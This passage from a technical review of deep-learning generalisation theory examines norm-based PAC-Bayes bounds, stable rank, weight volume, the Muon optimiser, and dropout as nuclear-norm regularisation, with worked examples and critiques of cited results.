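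Later work has reduced the excess but not removed it. The compression bound of Arora and colleagues is orders of magnitude smaller, and for the ninth layer of VGG-19 it gives about 37,000 effective parameters, compared with an actual count of 1.18 million. For the sixth layer, however, it gives 3.5 million, more than the actual 590,000. It also applies only to the compressed network, not the original. Ledent and colleagues say that their own bounds are also vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively. Shin obtains a non-vacuous bound for compressed networks by assuming that the weights are independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, but concedes that independence is probably unrealistic after training. Neyshabur and colleagues note that Dziugaite and Roy had already obtained a much tighter, non-vacuous bound, but they computed it numerically for a particular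 network, so it gives no formula in terms of norms.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) argues that a tight account of how a network resists noise needs not only the weights but also the lengths of its hidden activations and the Jacobians between its layers, both of which depend on the input. The thesis also shows that in some settings every bound of this general type is vacuous.

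Defenders of the norms can reply that a proxy only has to rank networks correctly, whereas a guarantee must be below 1 to be useful. Multiplying every value by $10^{10}$ leaves the ranking unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues used their bound in this way, as a scale for comparing margins, and on that scale the margins for true labels separated from those for random labels. Arora and colleagues rescaled their bound to the range of the observed error before comparing the two over training. After 120 epochs (passes through the data), the training error was almost zero but the test error was still improving. The bound also kept improving, though not to the same degree.

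The reply is fair, but the theorems do not support it. If the upper bound is 1,000 for one network and 2,000 for another, either could have the larger generalisation gap. The bound ranks them reliably only if it overstates the gap by a similar factor for both. This is doubtful when the networks differ in depth, because the bound includes a product of the layers' spectral norms. If each layer's spectral norm overstates the typical stretch by a factor of two, the product overstates it by a factor of about 1,000 in a ten-layer network and about a million in a twenty-layer one. The deeper network would rank far worse even if the two generalised equally well. The overstatement may be more consistent among networks of the same design. The experiments above tested only this easier case, since each kept the design fixed while changing the labels or the length of training.

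## The case that a higher stable rank is the better sign

If a layer's Frobenius norm stays fixed instead of its spectral norm, the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues also supports the opposite reading, that a high stable rank is a good sign.

### The same bound with the Frobenius norm fixed

The main term of the bound is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms times the sum of their stable ranks. Take one layer with spectral norm $s$ and Frobenius norm $F$, so that its stable rank is $F^2/s^2$. Let $S$ be the summed stable ranks of the other layers and $P$ the product of their squared spectral norms. The main term is then

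$$P s^2\left(S + \frac{F^2}{s^2}\right) = P\,(s^2 S + F^2).$$

With $F$ and the other layers fixed, only the term $s^2S$ can change. Lowering $s$ raises the layer's stable rank and lowers the bound, until all the layer's singular values are equal and $s$ cannot fall further.

Three identical layers, each at least 16 units wide, show how large the effect can be.

| Nonzero singular values of each layer | $F$ | $s$ | Stable rank | Main term |
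|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all equal to 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 64 × 12 = 768 |
| Sixteen, all equal to 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 1 × 48 = 48 |
| Two, both equal to 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 64 × 6 = 384 |

Spreading the first row's energy over sixteen directions in each layer quadruples the stable rank and divides the main term by 16. Halving the stable rank while keeping $s = 2$ only halves the main term. Flattening just one of the three layers would also halve it, since $16 \times (8 + 16) = 384$.

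According to this bound, a high stable rank is a good sign among networks with similar Frobenius norms, but only because it implies a small spectral norm. The same reasoning supports penalising spectral norms directly during training.

The comparison also assumes that the margins stay the same. The bound divides its main term by the squared margin, and flattening a layer's spectrum changes the function the network computes. Suppose the signal separating the classes lies along the most stretched direction of all three layers. Halving every spectral norm then divides the margins by 8 and the squared margin by 64, so despite the 16-fold gain, the bound becomes four times worse. A higher stable rank improves the guarantee only if the network can separate the classes without relying on a few strongly stretched directions.

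### Weight expansion

A separate argument for spread concerns the random variation of weights around a trained solution. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Expansion*, treat a layer's weights as a random vector $\mathbf w_l$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ and define its *weight volume* as

$$\mathrm{vol}(\mathbf w_l) = \frac{\det \Sigma_l}{\prod_i [\Sigma_l]_{ii}}.$$

This is the determinant of the weights' correlation matrix. It is 1 if the weights are uncorrelated and 0 if some weight is an exact linear function of the others. It is 0.75 for two weights with correlation 0.5, and about 0.011 for ten weights with that correlation between every pair.

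A trained network has only one set of weights, so Jin and colleagues use two methods to estimate the covariance of the weights. In the first, they repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, train for another epoch at a very low learning rate, and keep the result if the loss has barely changed. The volume of these samples describes the shape of the low-loss region around the solution. The second method estimates the same covariance from the curvature of the loss.

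The link to generalisation is again a PAC-Bayes bound. Neyshabur and colleagues used independent noise on every weight. Jin and colleagues allow correlations within a layer but keep each weight's variance at $\sigma^2$, and they centre the prior on the initial weights instead of zero. If $\Delta_l$ is the Frobenius norm of the change that training makes to layer $l$, the divergence from the prior becomes

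$$KL = \sum_l \frac{\Delta_l^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \frac12 \sum_l \ln \mathrm{vol}(\mathbf w_l).$$

The second term comes from the ratio of the determinants of the two distributions' covariance matrices. Correlated noise occupies a smaller volume of weight space than independent noise of the same variance, so it lies further from the prior. A larger volume therefore tightens the bound, other things being equal.

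Why should dropout enlarge the volume? Jin and colleagues analyse a single training step and model dropout as independent noise that multiplies the gradient updates of different units. With dropping probability $q$, the noise leaves the covariance of two units' updates unchanged but raises the variance of each by a factor of at least $1/(1-q)$. The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations, so

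$$|\rho_{\text{dropout}}| \le (1-q)\,|\rho_{\text{normal}}|.$$

At $q = 0.3$, for example, a correlation of 0.5 falls to at most 0.35. A second lemma extends the reduction to the updated weights.

The argument has gaps. It assumes that the gradients have the same distribution with and without dropout, apart from the multiplying noise, and it covers only one step. Jin and colleagues also note that lower correlations usually but not always mean a larger volume. Finally, the bound holds each weight's variance fixed, but dropout lowers the correlation by raising that variance, so the two halves of the theory don't fully match.

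Their experiments show the volume rising with dropout. The table gives the results for VGG16, an image classifier, with the volume estimated by sampling to within about 0.02.

| Data and weight decay | Dropout | Volume | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | No | 0.05 | 99.3% | 84.35% | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, none | Yes | 0.12 | 88.1% | 84.01% | 4.1 |
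| CIFAR-10, 0.0005 | No | 0.05 | 99.6% | 92.34% | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.0005 | Yes | 0.13 | 98.8% | 93.40% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100, none | No | 0.06 | 99.1% | 48.67% | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, none | Yes | 0.14 | 64.0% | 51.88% | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.0005 | No | 0.06 | 98.9% | 69.80% | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.0005 | Yes | 0.15 | 91.3% | 69.70% | 21.6 |

Dropout more than doubled the volume and narrowed the gap in every pair. In two of the four pairs, however, test accuracy slipped slightly. On CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the gap shrank by 11 points because the network did worse on its training images, not because it did better on new ones. (The test loss did fall, from 0.89 to 0.60.)

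The results for weight decay fit the theory less well. Without dropout, adding weight decay raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points and halved the gap, but the volume stayed at 0.05. Jin and colleagues accept that weight decay and batch normalisation (a method that rescales each layer's activations) improve generalisation by other means. Volume is therefore at most a sign of the kind of improvement that dropout brings.

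The improvement is also much too large for the bound to explain. If the volume rose from 0.05 to 0.12 in each of the 15 weight layers, the divergence would fall by about 6.6. With 50,000 training images, that would lower the bound on the error rate by less than one percentage point, but the gap fell by 11 points.

Volume does better as a proxy. Jin and colleagues trained 864 networks that varied in depth, width, learning rate and dropout rate, and tested how well different measures ordered pairs of networks by their generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, adding volume to a measure based on the sharpness of the loss cut the average ordering error from 0.51 to 0.38 for VGG networks and from 0.44 to 0.32 for AlexNets. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. Much of this improvement may come from detecting dropout. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (complete information), the combined measure scored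 0.57 for telling which of two VGG networks had more dropout, but only 0.04 for telling which had the larger generalisation gap.

Jin and colleagues also tried to change the volume without dropout. They added noise designed to make activations or backpropagated errors less correlated, which enlarged the volume and lowered the test loss on four data sets. Random noise on the weights gave a smaller volume and a higher test loss. This is better evidence than a correlation, but they kept only the weight-noise runs in which the volume contracted. Each kind of noise also affects training in other ways.

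Volume and stable rank both increase with spread, but one does not determine the other, because volume depends on how the weights vary around the trained matrix while stable rank depends on the matrix itself. For example, if we add independent noise of equal variance to every entry of diag(3,1,1) and diag(1,1,1), both have a volume of 1, but their stable ranks are 1.22 and 3. Jin and colleagues did not measure stable rank, so their results do not show that dropout raises it or that raising it would improve generalisation.

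Volume is closer to flatness, which means that the loss changes little around the trained weights. Flatter networks are thought to generalise better, and this idea has some independent support. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 sharper solutions had larger generalisation gaps, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 within each optimiser. That relation also does not involve the singular values of the weights.

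### Stable rank collapse in failing training runs

Recent work on language models gives more direct support for keeping stable rank high, though the benefit is that training does not break down. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the gradients suddenly explode and the loss jumps. In a model with 5 million parameters, the stable rank of the early layers' weights fell sharply around step 20,000, before the explosion. The Jacobians of neighbouring layers also became more aligned, meaning that the output direction one layer stretched most came closer to the input direction the next layer stretched most.

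Their explanation assumes a roughly constant Frobenius norm, which they expect over short stretches of training with Adam and similar optimisers. A fall in stable rank from 16 to 4 then doubles the spectral norm. When successive layers are aligned, their stretching multiplies, so gradients can grow exponentially with depth. Their main theorem is that if each of $L$ layer Jacobians has a spectral norm of at least $M$, and each neighbouring pair has an alignment of at least $a$ (the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions), the product of the Jacobians has a spectral norm of at least $(aM)^L/a$.

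As stated, the theorem is false. The proof needs each layer to align with the combined effect of all the layers below it, which alignment with the nearest layer does not ensure. A counterexample is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.005&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

All three matrices on the left have a spectral norm of 1 and both neighbouring alignments are about 0.71, so by the theorem their product should have a norm of at least 0.5, but its actual norm is 0.005. The mechanism may still operate in the models Ren and colleagues trained, where the predicted lower bound closely followed the growth of the gradients, but only the experiments support it.

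The experiments change the stable rank directly. Every 100 steps, MSign makes all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix equal and rescales the matrix to its previous Frobenius norm. For example, it would turn diag(3,1,1) into diag(1.91,1.91,1.91). This is the fixed-Frobenius change from the derivation above. Ren and colleagues tested MSign on four language models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training failed in all four after about 2,000 to 50,000 steps, while training with MSign remained stable.

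They also varied where and how often they applied the method to the two smaller models. Treating only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, prevented failure, but treating only the other main layers did not. Applying the method at any interval from 10 to 10,000 steps worked, but applying it every 100,000 steps did not.

The least frequent restoration that still prevented failure gave the best predictions. On the 40-million-parameter model, test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 92.7 with restoration every 10 steps, 74.0 with every 100, 75.7 with every 1,000 and 69.5 with every 10,000. A very low stable rank can evidently accompany a breakdown in training, and raising it can prevent one, but these figures give no reason to keep it as high as possible. Ren and colleagues do not report generalisation gaps, and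 they had no successful run without MSign for comparison.

### The rank of features learned with Muon

Muon, an optimiser used to train several large language models, equalises the singular values of each *update* to a weight matrix. If the averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon moves the weights along $UV^\top$, so strong and weak directions receive steps of equal size. This might produce networks that use more directions.

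Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found such an effect in the hidden states, the vectors that a network computes for each input. They stacked the hidden states of many inputs into a matrix and measured its effective rank, using squared singular values in the entropy. With squared values, diag(3,1,1) has an effective rank of 1.82 instead of 2.59. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, an image classifier, the effective rank was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 1.86 with Adam. In the language model GPT-2, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

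Muon also produced more useful features. For two image models and two language models, training with Muon gave the best average performance on corrupted inputs, such as blurred images and text with typing errors. The features of the Muon-trained image models matched or beat those from the other optimisers in all eight comparisons on new classification tasks, and the Muon-trained language models did better after further training on instructions.

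The higher rank may not explain these advantages. On ViT-S, SGD produced almost twice the effective rank that Adam did, but the network trained with Adam was more robust and its features transferred better. Muon's advantage may also depend on the problem and the tuning. Ruan and colleagues tuned each optimiser's learning rate separately, but Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) found in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* that several reported advantages were sensitive to such settings. They also found that Muon did not consistently beat AdamW, a common version of Adam, at approximating matrices of low rank.

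Ruan and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a one-layer classifier. The classes form groups of $n$, and each class has one input with a component of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a component of strength $b \ge a$ of its own. The key quantity $\rho$ is how strongly the classifier's outputs separate groups, relative to how strongly they separate classes within a group:

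$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b}, \qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1 + \frac{an}{b}.$$

With $a = b$ and $n = 99$, the ratio is 10 for Muon and 100 for Adam. The more balanced outputs have a higher effective rank and, at the same training loss, a larger average margin. The theorem applies to large numbers of groups and classes, and a similar result holds against gradient descent except at extremely small losses. But the training loss covers every input in this problem, so there is no new data to generalise to. The theorem connects rank to margin, which here is the raw difference in scores, uncorrected for the size of the weights.

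Low stable rank plays a different part in the speed of training. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, compared the guaranteed fall in the loss from one Muon-style step with that from one ordinary gradient step. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$ and incoming activations $A$,

$$\frac{\text{guaranteed fall, Muon-style}}{\text{guaranteed fall, ordinary}} \approx \frac{\|G\|_*^2/\|G\|_F^2}{\|A\|_F^2/\|A\|_2^2}.$$

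The denominator on the right is the stable rank of the activations. If the gradient has three equal singular values and $A$ is diag(3,1,1), the ratio is 3/1.22, or about 2.5. In a small language model, Davis and Drusvyatskiy found stable ranks far below the maximum of 3,072 throughout training. Equalised updates should therefore help most when the activations have low stable rank, but the expected benefit is a faster fall in training loss, not better generalisation.

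### Rank and performance on new data

Evidence that bears more directly on generalisation is less favourable to high rank. Shehper and Vaswani trained small networks on 12 arithmetic tasks in which networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. The final weight matrix and the activations entering it both had their energy spread over many directions when a network had memorised the examples, and over few once it generalised.

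Shehper and Vaswani found a more mixed result in their 3-billion-parameter language models. They tracked the unembedding matrix's largest squared singular value as a share of the sum of all its squared singular values, which is the reciprocal of the stable rank. With Adam, this share grew during training for every size of data set, so the stable rank fell whether or not the model overfitted. Only the activations distinguished the overfitted models, by becoming more spread out. With Muon, the overfitted models' weights were also more spread out, so their stable rank was higher. The optimiser may not be the reason for this difference, because only the Muon runs used weight decay. Shehper and Vaswani did not test whether reducing the spread would prevent overfitting.

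In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath built a task on which a network can fit the training data perfectly with or without finding the task's common structure. Seven input sources each encode the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and a shared linear layer connects them to seven outputs. The correct answer for a number is the same whatever its source, but training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted these 14. With SGD, the shared layer had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, and the network also answered the other 35 pairings correctly. With the simplified Muon, the layer had a much higher effective rank and the network failed on those 35.

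Their theory of linear networks suggests why. Gradient descent from small starting weights learns the strongest singular direction first and adds weaker ones later, so it reaches simple solutions before complicated ones. Muon-style updates learn all the directions at once and can fit each training pairing separately before any common solution emerges. The task is tiny, and it is a harder test of generalisation than usual because the unseen pairings differ systematically from the training data. Still, the network with the higher-rank weights clearly generalised worse.

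Learning weak directions early can also help. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to handwritten digit images, whose position revealed the label, and tested the networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy because it learned the stronger signal from the digit first. When the pixel was bright enough to become the stronger signal, SGD relied on it and Muon did better.

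## What dropout does to the singular values of a linear network

The dispute over high and low stable rank matters for noisy regularisation only if noise consistently raises or consistently lowers the stable rank. For a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, a short calculation gives the direction and size of the change.

Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$, with no ReLU between the layers. It can represent only linear maps, but training still adjusts the two layers separately, and dropout still acts on the hidden units between them. Let there be $h$ hidden units. Unit $i$ has incoming weights $v_i$ (row $i$ of $W_1$) and outgoing weights $u_i$ (column $i$ of $W_2$), so the whole map is

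$$W = W_2W_1 = \sum_{i=1}^h u_i v_i^\top.$$

Suppose the correct output is $y = Mx$ for a fixed matrix $M$, and the inputs are *isotropic*, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1.

### Averaging over the mask

With surviving units scaled up by $1/p$, dropout multiplies the activation of unit $i$ by a random factor $\xi_i$ with mean 1 and variance $\lambda = (1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping the unit. For a single input, the average loss over the masks is

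$$\mathbb E_\xi\Big\|y - \sum_i \xi_i u_i v_i^\top x\Big\|^2 = \|y - Wx\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \|u_i\|^2 (v_i^\top x)^2.$$

The noise adds $\sum_i(\xi_i - 1)u_i v_i^\top x$ to the output. This has mean zero, so it does not interact with the error $y - Wx$, and the masks are independent, so the contributions of different units do not interact either. Only the variance of each unit's contribution remains. For isotropic inputs, $v_i^\top x$ has a mean square of $\|v_i\|^2$, and averaging over the inputs gives

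$$\|M - W\|_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^h \|u_i\|^2\|v_i\|^2.$$

The second term is the induced regulariser. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) start from this formula in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*. The calculation uses only the mean and variance of $\xi_i$, so multiplicative Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance induces the same penalty.

### The smallest penalty for a given map

Many pairs of layers produce the same $W$, and they do not all incur the same penalty. Call $a_i = \|u_i\|\|v_i\|$ the load on unit $i$. Then

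$$\sum_i a_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac1h\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2 \;\ge\; \frac1h\|W\|_*^2.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality if every unit has the same load. The second follows from the triangle inequality for the nuclear norm, since the only nonzero singular value of each $u_iv_i^\top$ is $a_i$, so its nuclear norm is also $a_i$.

Both inequalities can hold with equality at once, provided $h$ is at least the rank of $W$. If $W = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, padded with zeros so that $S$ is $h \times h$, then the factors $W_2 = US^{1/2}Q$ and $W_1 = Q^\top S^{1/2}V^\top$ have product $W$ for every orthogonal matrix $Q$. Mianjy and colleagues prove that some $Q$ gives every unit a load of $\|W\|_*/h$, and they give an algorithm to find it. For diag(3,1) and two hidden units, $Q = I$ gives loads of 3 and 1, whose squares sum to 10. Rotating by 45 degrees gives each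 unit a load of 2, and the sum falls to 8, which is $4^2/2$.

Mianjy and colleagues call such a network *equalised*. The inventors of dropout wanted to prevent co-adaptation, where units depend on a few particular others, and equalisation is a precise version of that aim. Mianjy and colleagues trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units at three dropout rates. As predicted, the loss converged to its theoretical minimum and the variance of the loads fell to zero. The variance fell faster at higher dropout rates. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) analyse two-layer networks that see each example only once, and also find that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units.

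### Subtracting the same amount from every singular value

Training with dropout in this setting therefore amounts to solving

$$\min_W \; \|M - W\|_F^2 + \mu\|W\|_*^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{\lambda}{h}.$$

The best $W$ has the same singular vectors as $M$, so only its singular values $s_i$ remain to be found. Let $\sigma_i$ now be the singular values of $M$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

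$$s_i = \sigma_i - \mu\sum_j s_j.$$

The amount subtracted is the same for every $i$. A singular value too small to bear the subtraction becomes zero. If $\rho$ values survive, adding up their equations gives the amount as

$$\alpha = \frac{\mu\,(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_\rho)}{1 + \rho\mu}.$$

If $M$ = diag(3,1) and the network has two hidden units and a dropout rate of one half, then $\mu = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5 \times 3/1.5 = 1$, and the solution has singular values 2 and 0. The spectral norm falls from 3 to 2, and the stable rank falls from 10/9 (about 1.11) to 1. The stable rank falls because the squared Frobenius norm shrinks by a slightly larger factor (from 10 to 4) than the squared spectral norm (from 9 to 4).

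| Share of units dropped | $\mu$ | Singular values of $W$ | Stable rank | $\lVert M-W\rVert_F^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3, 1 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.125 | 2.6, 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 5 |

The fall in stable rank is general. The stable rank is the sum of the squared ratios $(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)^2$, and for every singular value that survives,

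$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1} - \frac{\sigma_i - \alpha}{\sigma_1 - \alpha} = \frac{\alpha(\sigma_1 - \sigma_i)}{\sigma_1(\sigma_1 - \alpha)} \ge 0.$$

Subtracting 1 reduces the larger singular value in the example by a third and the smaller one to zero. Shrinking the singular values by a constant amount in this way lowers the stable rank unless all the nonzero values are equal. For example, subtracting less than 1 from each singular value of diag(1,1,1) leaves its stable rank at 3.

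In this setting, theory therefore predicts a smaller spectral norm and a lower stable rank, the combination that Nguyen and colleagues proposed for their correlated Gaussian dropout. This prediction requires a hidden layer. If the network is a single matrix and dropout acts on its inputs, the same averaging gives a penalty of $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$. The solution is then $M/(1+\lambda)$, which divides every singular value of $M$ by $1+\lambda$ and leaves the stable rank unchanged.

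Weight decay can also produce a nuclear norm penalty. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) restates the known result that weight decay on a linear network with $L$ weight matrices acts on the whole map as a Schatten penalty with exponent $2/L$. With two matrices the exponent is 1, which gives the nuclear norm. If a network trained with both dropout and weight decay learns a low-rank map, either might therefore be the cause.

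Dropout differs more clearly from weight decay in nonlinear networks. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on MNIST with dropout, then looked for the multiple of the squared weights that best accounted for the remaining gradient of the training loss. This penalty accounted for only a small part of the gradient, and retraining with it in place of dropout did not recover the test performance. These results are evidence against simply equating dropout with weight decay, but they do not test the low-rank account, because the study did not try a nuclear-norm penalty.

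The last column of the table shows that any dropout makes the predictions worse here, because the calculation averages over all possible inputs and labels without noise, which leaves nothing to overfit. Shrinking the singular values can help only when a finite or noisy sample distorts them. For example, if the true values were 2.5 and 0, and chance patterns in the data raised the estimates to 3 and 1, shrinking them to 2 and 0 would cut the squared error from 1.25 to 0.25. Consistent with this, Mori and Mignacco found that the best dropout rate rises with the amount of noise in the data.

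### The penalty weakens as the network widens

Since $\mu = \lambda/h$, widening the network weakens the penalty at a given dropout rate. With a target of diag(3,1), 200 hidden units and half of them dropped, $\mu$ is 0.005, so the singular values fall by only about 0.02 and the stable rank barely changes. Pal and colleagues prove that adding units can make the penalty on any given map arbitrarily small. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (2017), which first connected dropout with the nuclear norm, makes the related point that, at a fixed rate, the regulariser favours needlessly large factorisations.

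The dropout rate must rise with the width to keep $\mu$ constant. If $\mu$ is 1, a network with 100 hidden units needs a dropout rate of about 99%, which keeps about one unit on average at each step. Rates near one half are much more common.

A second difficulty concerns the learning rate, because the calculation replaces random masks with their average, which is reasonable if each step is small. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) analysed two-layer networks whose units have bounded and smooth outputs, as the width grows without limit. The penalty remains only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as one over the width, which they call impractically small. The number of active units must also stay bounded, so the share of units kept must also shrink in proportion to one over the width. At larger learning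 rates the penalty disappears, and dropout has the same effect as computing the gradient for the full network and then updating a random subset of the units. Their theorem does not cover linear or ReLU units without further work, but it makes the nuclear-norm account doubtful for very wide layers.

### Deeper linear networks

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extend the analysis to any number of hidden layers. With dropout on all of them, the masks of different layers multiply, and the regulariser becomes a sum over every non-empty set of hidden layers. For isotropic inputs, it is always at least $\nu\|W\|_*^2$, where $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. If the $k$ hidden layers have widths $h_1, \dots, h_k$, their definition of $\nu$ multiplies out to

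$$\nu = \prod_{j=1}^k\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{h_j}\Big) - 1.$$

With one hidden layer this is $\lambda/h$, as before. It grows with depth and the dropout rate and falls with width. With half the units dropped, two hidden layers of two units each give $1.5^2 - 1 = 1.25$, compared with 0.5 for one such layer.

The result is slightly weaker for networks with more than one hidden layer. Mianjy and Arora prove that $\nu\|W\|_*^2$ is the convex envelope of the smallest penalty on $W$, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds that penalty. The two are equal only if an equalised network can produce $W$. This is always possible with one hidden layer, but for deeper networks Mianjy and Arora prove it only for maps of rank one and leave other maps open.

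Their formula for the solution therefore covers only targets that dropout reduces to rank one. The condition is

$$\sigma_1 - \sigma_2 \ge \frac{\sigma_2}{\nu},$$

and the solution keeps a single singular value of $\sigma_1/(1+\nu)$. The target diag(3,1) meets the condition exactly at $\nu = 0.5$, which gives 2 and 0 again. At $\nu = 1.25$ the surviving value is 1.33. In networks of ordinary size the condition is very demanding. Three hidden layers of 1,000 units with half the units dropped give a $\nu$ of about 0.003, so the largest singular value has to be about 334 times the second.

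Outside that case, the evidence is experimental. Mianjy and Arora trained deep linear networks on targets of low rank plus a little noise. Higher dropout rates shrank the singular values of the final map more and set more of them to zero. The remaining nonzero values did not all fall by the same amount, so the proof that the stable rank falls does not apply directly. The stable rank still falls if the smaller values shrink by a larger proportion than the largest one.

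### Unequal and correlated inputs

Isotropy is a strong assumption, and it affects both the sign and the size of the predicted change in stable rank. For general inputs with second-moment matrix $C = \mathbb E[xx^\top]$, dropout penalises the nuclear norm of $WC^{1/2}$, which weights each input direction by how much the data vary along it. Shrinkage lowers the stable rank of this weighted map but can raise that of $W$ itself.

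Take the target diag(3,1) and $\mu = 0.5$ once more, but let the second input coordinate have a root mean square of 6. The weighted target is diag(3,6). Subtracting 2.25 from each value gives diag(0.75, 3.75), and undoing the weighting gives

$$W = \text{diag}(0.75,\; 0.625).$$

The stable rank of the weighted map falls from 1.25 to 1.04, while that of $W$ rises from 1.11 to 1.69. Someone who measured only the weights would conclude that dropout had spread their energy more evenly across the singular values.

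The theoretical paper *Dropout*, by Arora, Bartlett, Mianjy and Srebro, goes further and argues that without isotropy the penalty on a linear network amounts to rescaling the map and does not usefully limit capacity. The supporting calculation is for networks with a single output. A single-output linear map has only one nonzero singular value, so shrinking that value rescales the map, whatever the inputs. With several outputs, as in the example above, the penalty still shrinks different directions by different proportions. The objection therefore seems to me stronger against single-output regression than against linear networks in general.

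### Dropping blocks of units or single weights

DropBlock, a variant of dropout for image networks, drops neighbouring units together. Pal and colleagues analyse a version that divides the hidden layer into fixed blocks of $b$ units and switches each block on or off as a whole. The induced regulariser is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the blocks' contributions to the output. In a wide enough network, its minimum for a map with singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ is

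$$\frac{\lambda b}{h}\;\max_{1 \le \rho \le b}\left(\sum_{i<\rho} s_i^2 + \frac{\big(\sum_{i\ge\rho} s_i\big)^2}{b-\rho+1}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the square of a *spectral k-support norm*. It penalises the largest singular values like the squared Frobenius norm and the remaining ones like the squared nuclear norm. When each block is a single unit, the formula reduces to the dropout penalty. If the blocks are at least as large as the rank of the map, only the Frobenius part remains, and the penalty no longer favours low rank.

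DropBlock divides the leading singular values by a constant and subtracts a constant from the others. For a target of diag(3,1,1) and $\lambda/h = 0.5$, ordinary dropout gives singular values of 2, 0 and 0, while DropBlock with blocks of two gives 1.5, 0.33 and 0.33. DropBlock therefore has the lower spectral norm but the higher stable rank, at 1.10 compared with 1 for ordinary dropout and 1.22 for the target. Even in a linear network, changing the kind of noise can lower one proxy while raising the other.

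Pal and colleagues also apply the result to nonlinear networks with noise on the last hidden layer only. If the layers below are flexible enough to produce any activations, the penalty falls on the matrix of predictions for all the training examples. They tested this with ResNet-50 on small samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 80 units in the last hidden layer, dropped in blocks of five. The singular values of the prediction matrix closely matched the theory, except for the smallest one. This is good evidence about the outputs on the training images, but not about the spectra of the weights.

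For DropConnect, which removes individual weights, Pal and colleagues derive the same regulariser as for dropout. They state the theorem for any inputs, but it holds only if the input coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose the input is always (1,1) and a hidden unit has incoming weights (1,−1). The unit's activation is zero, so dropping it changes nothing and dropout imposes no penalty, but DropConnect does impose one because dropping either weight changes the activation. For isotropic inputs the two penalties agree, so DropConnect shrinks singular values exactly as dropout does. The experiment that confirmed the equivalence used standard Gaussian inputs, which are isotropic.

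### Generalisation bounds from the penalty itself

*Dropout* goes further than the results above by showing that a small penalty limits overfitting in matrix completion, the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix, such as users' ratings of films they have not seen. The model is a product of two factors, and dropout removes matching columns of both. If every entry is equally likely to be observed, the smallest average penalty is again proportional to the squared nuclear norm. Otherwise, each row and column must be multiplied by the square root of its sampling probability before the norm is taken.

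Let $D$ be the larger dimension of the matrix and $m$ the number of observed entries, and let $\alpha$ now stand for $h$ times the average penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$. Under conditions on the sampling, and with predictions clipped to lie between −1 and 1, the squared error on new entries exceeds the training error by at most

$$8\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha D\ln D + \tfrac14\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

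with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound needs no separate limit on the norms of the factors. For uniformly sampled entries between −1 and 1, a matrix of rank $k$ has a factorisation with $\alpha$ at most $k$, so the number of observations needed grows as $kD\ln D$ and not as the number of entries. The guarantee itself is still weak. For the film ratings described next, $D$ is 72,000 and $m$ is at most 10 million, so even $\alpha = 1$ gives about 3.2, when the squared error of a clipped prediction cannot exceed 4.

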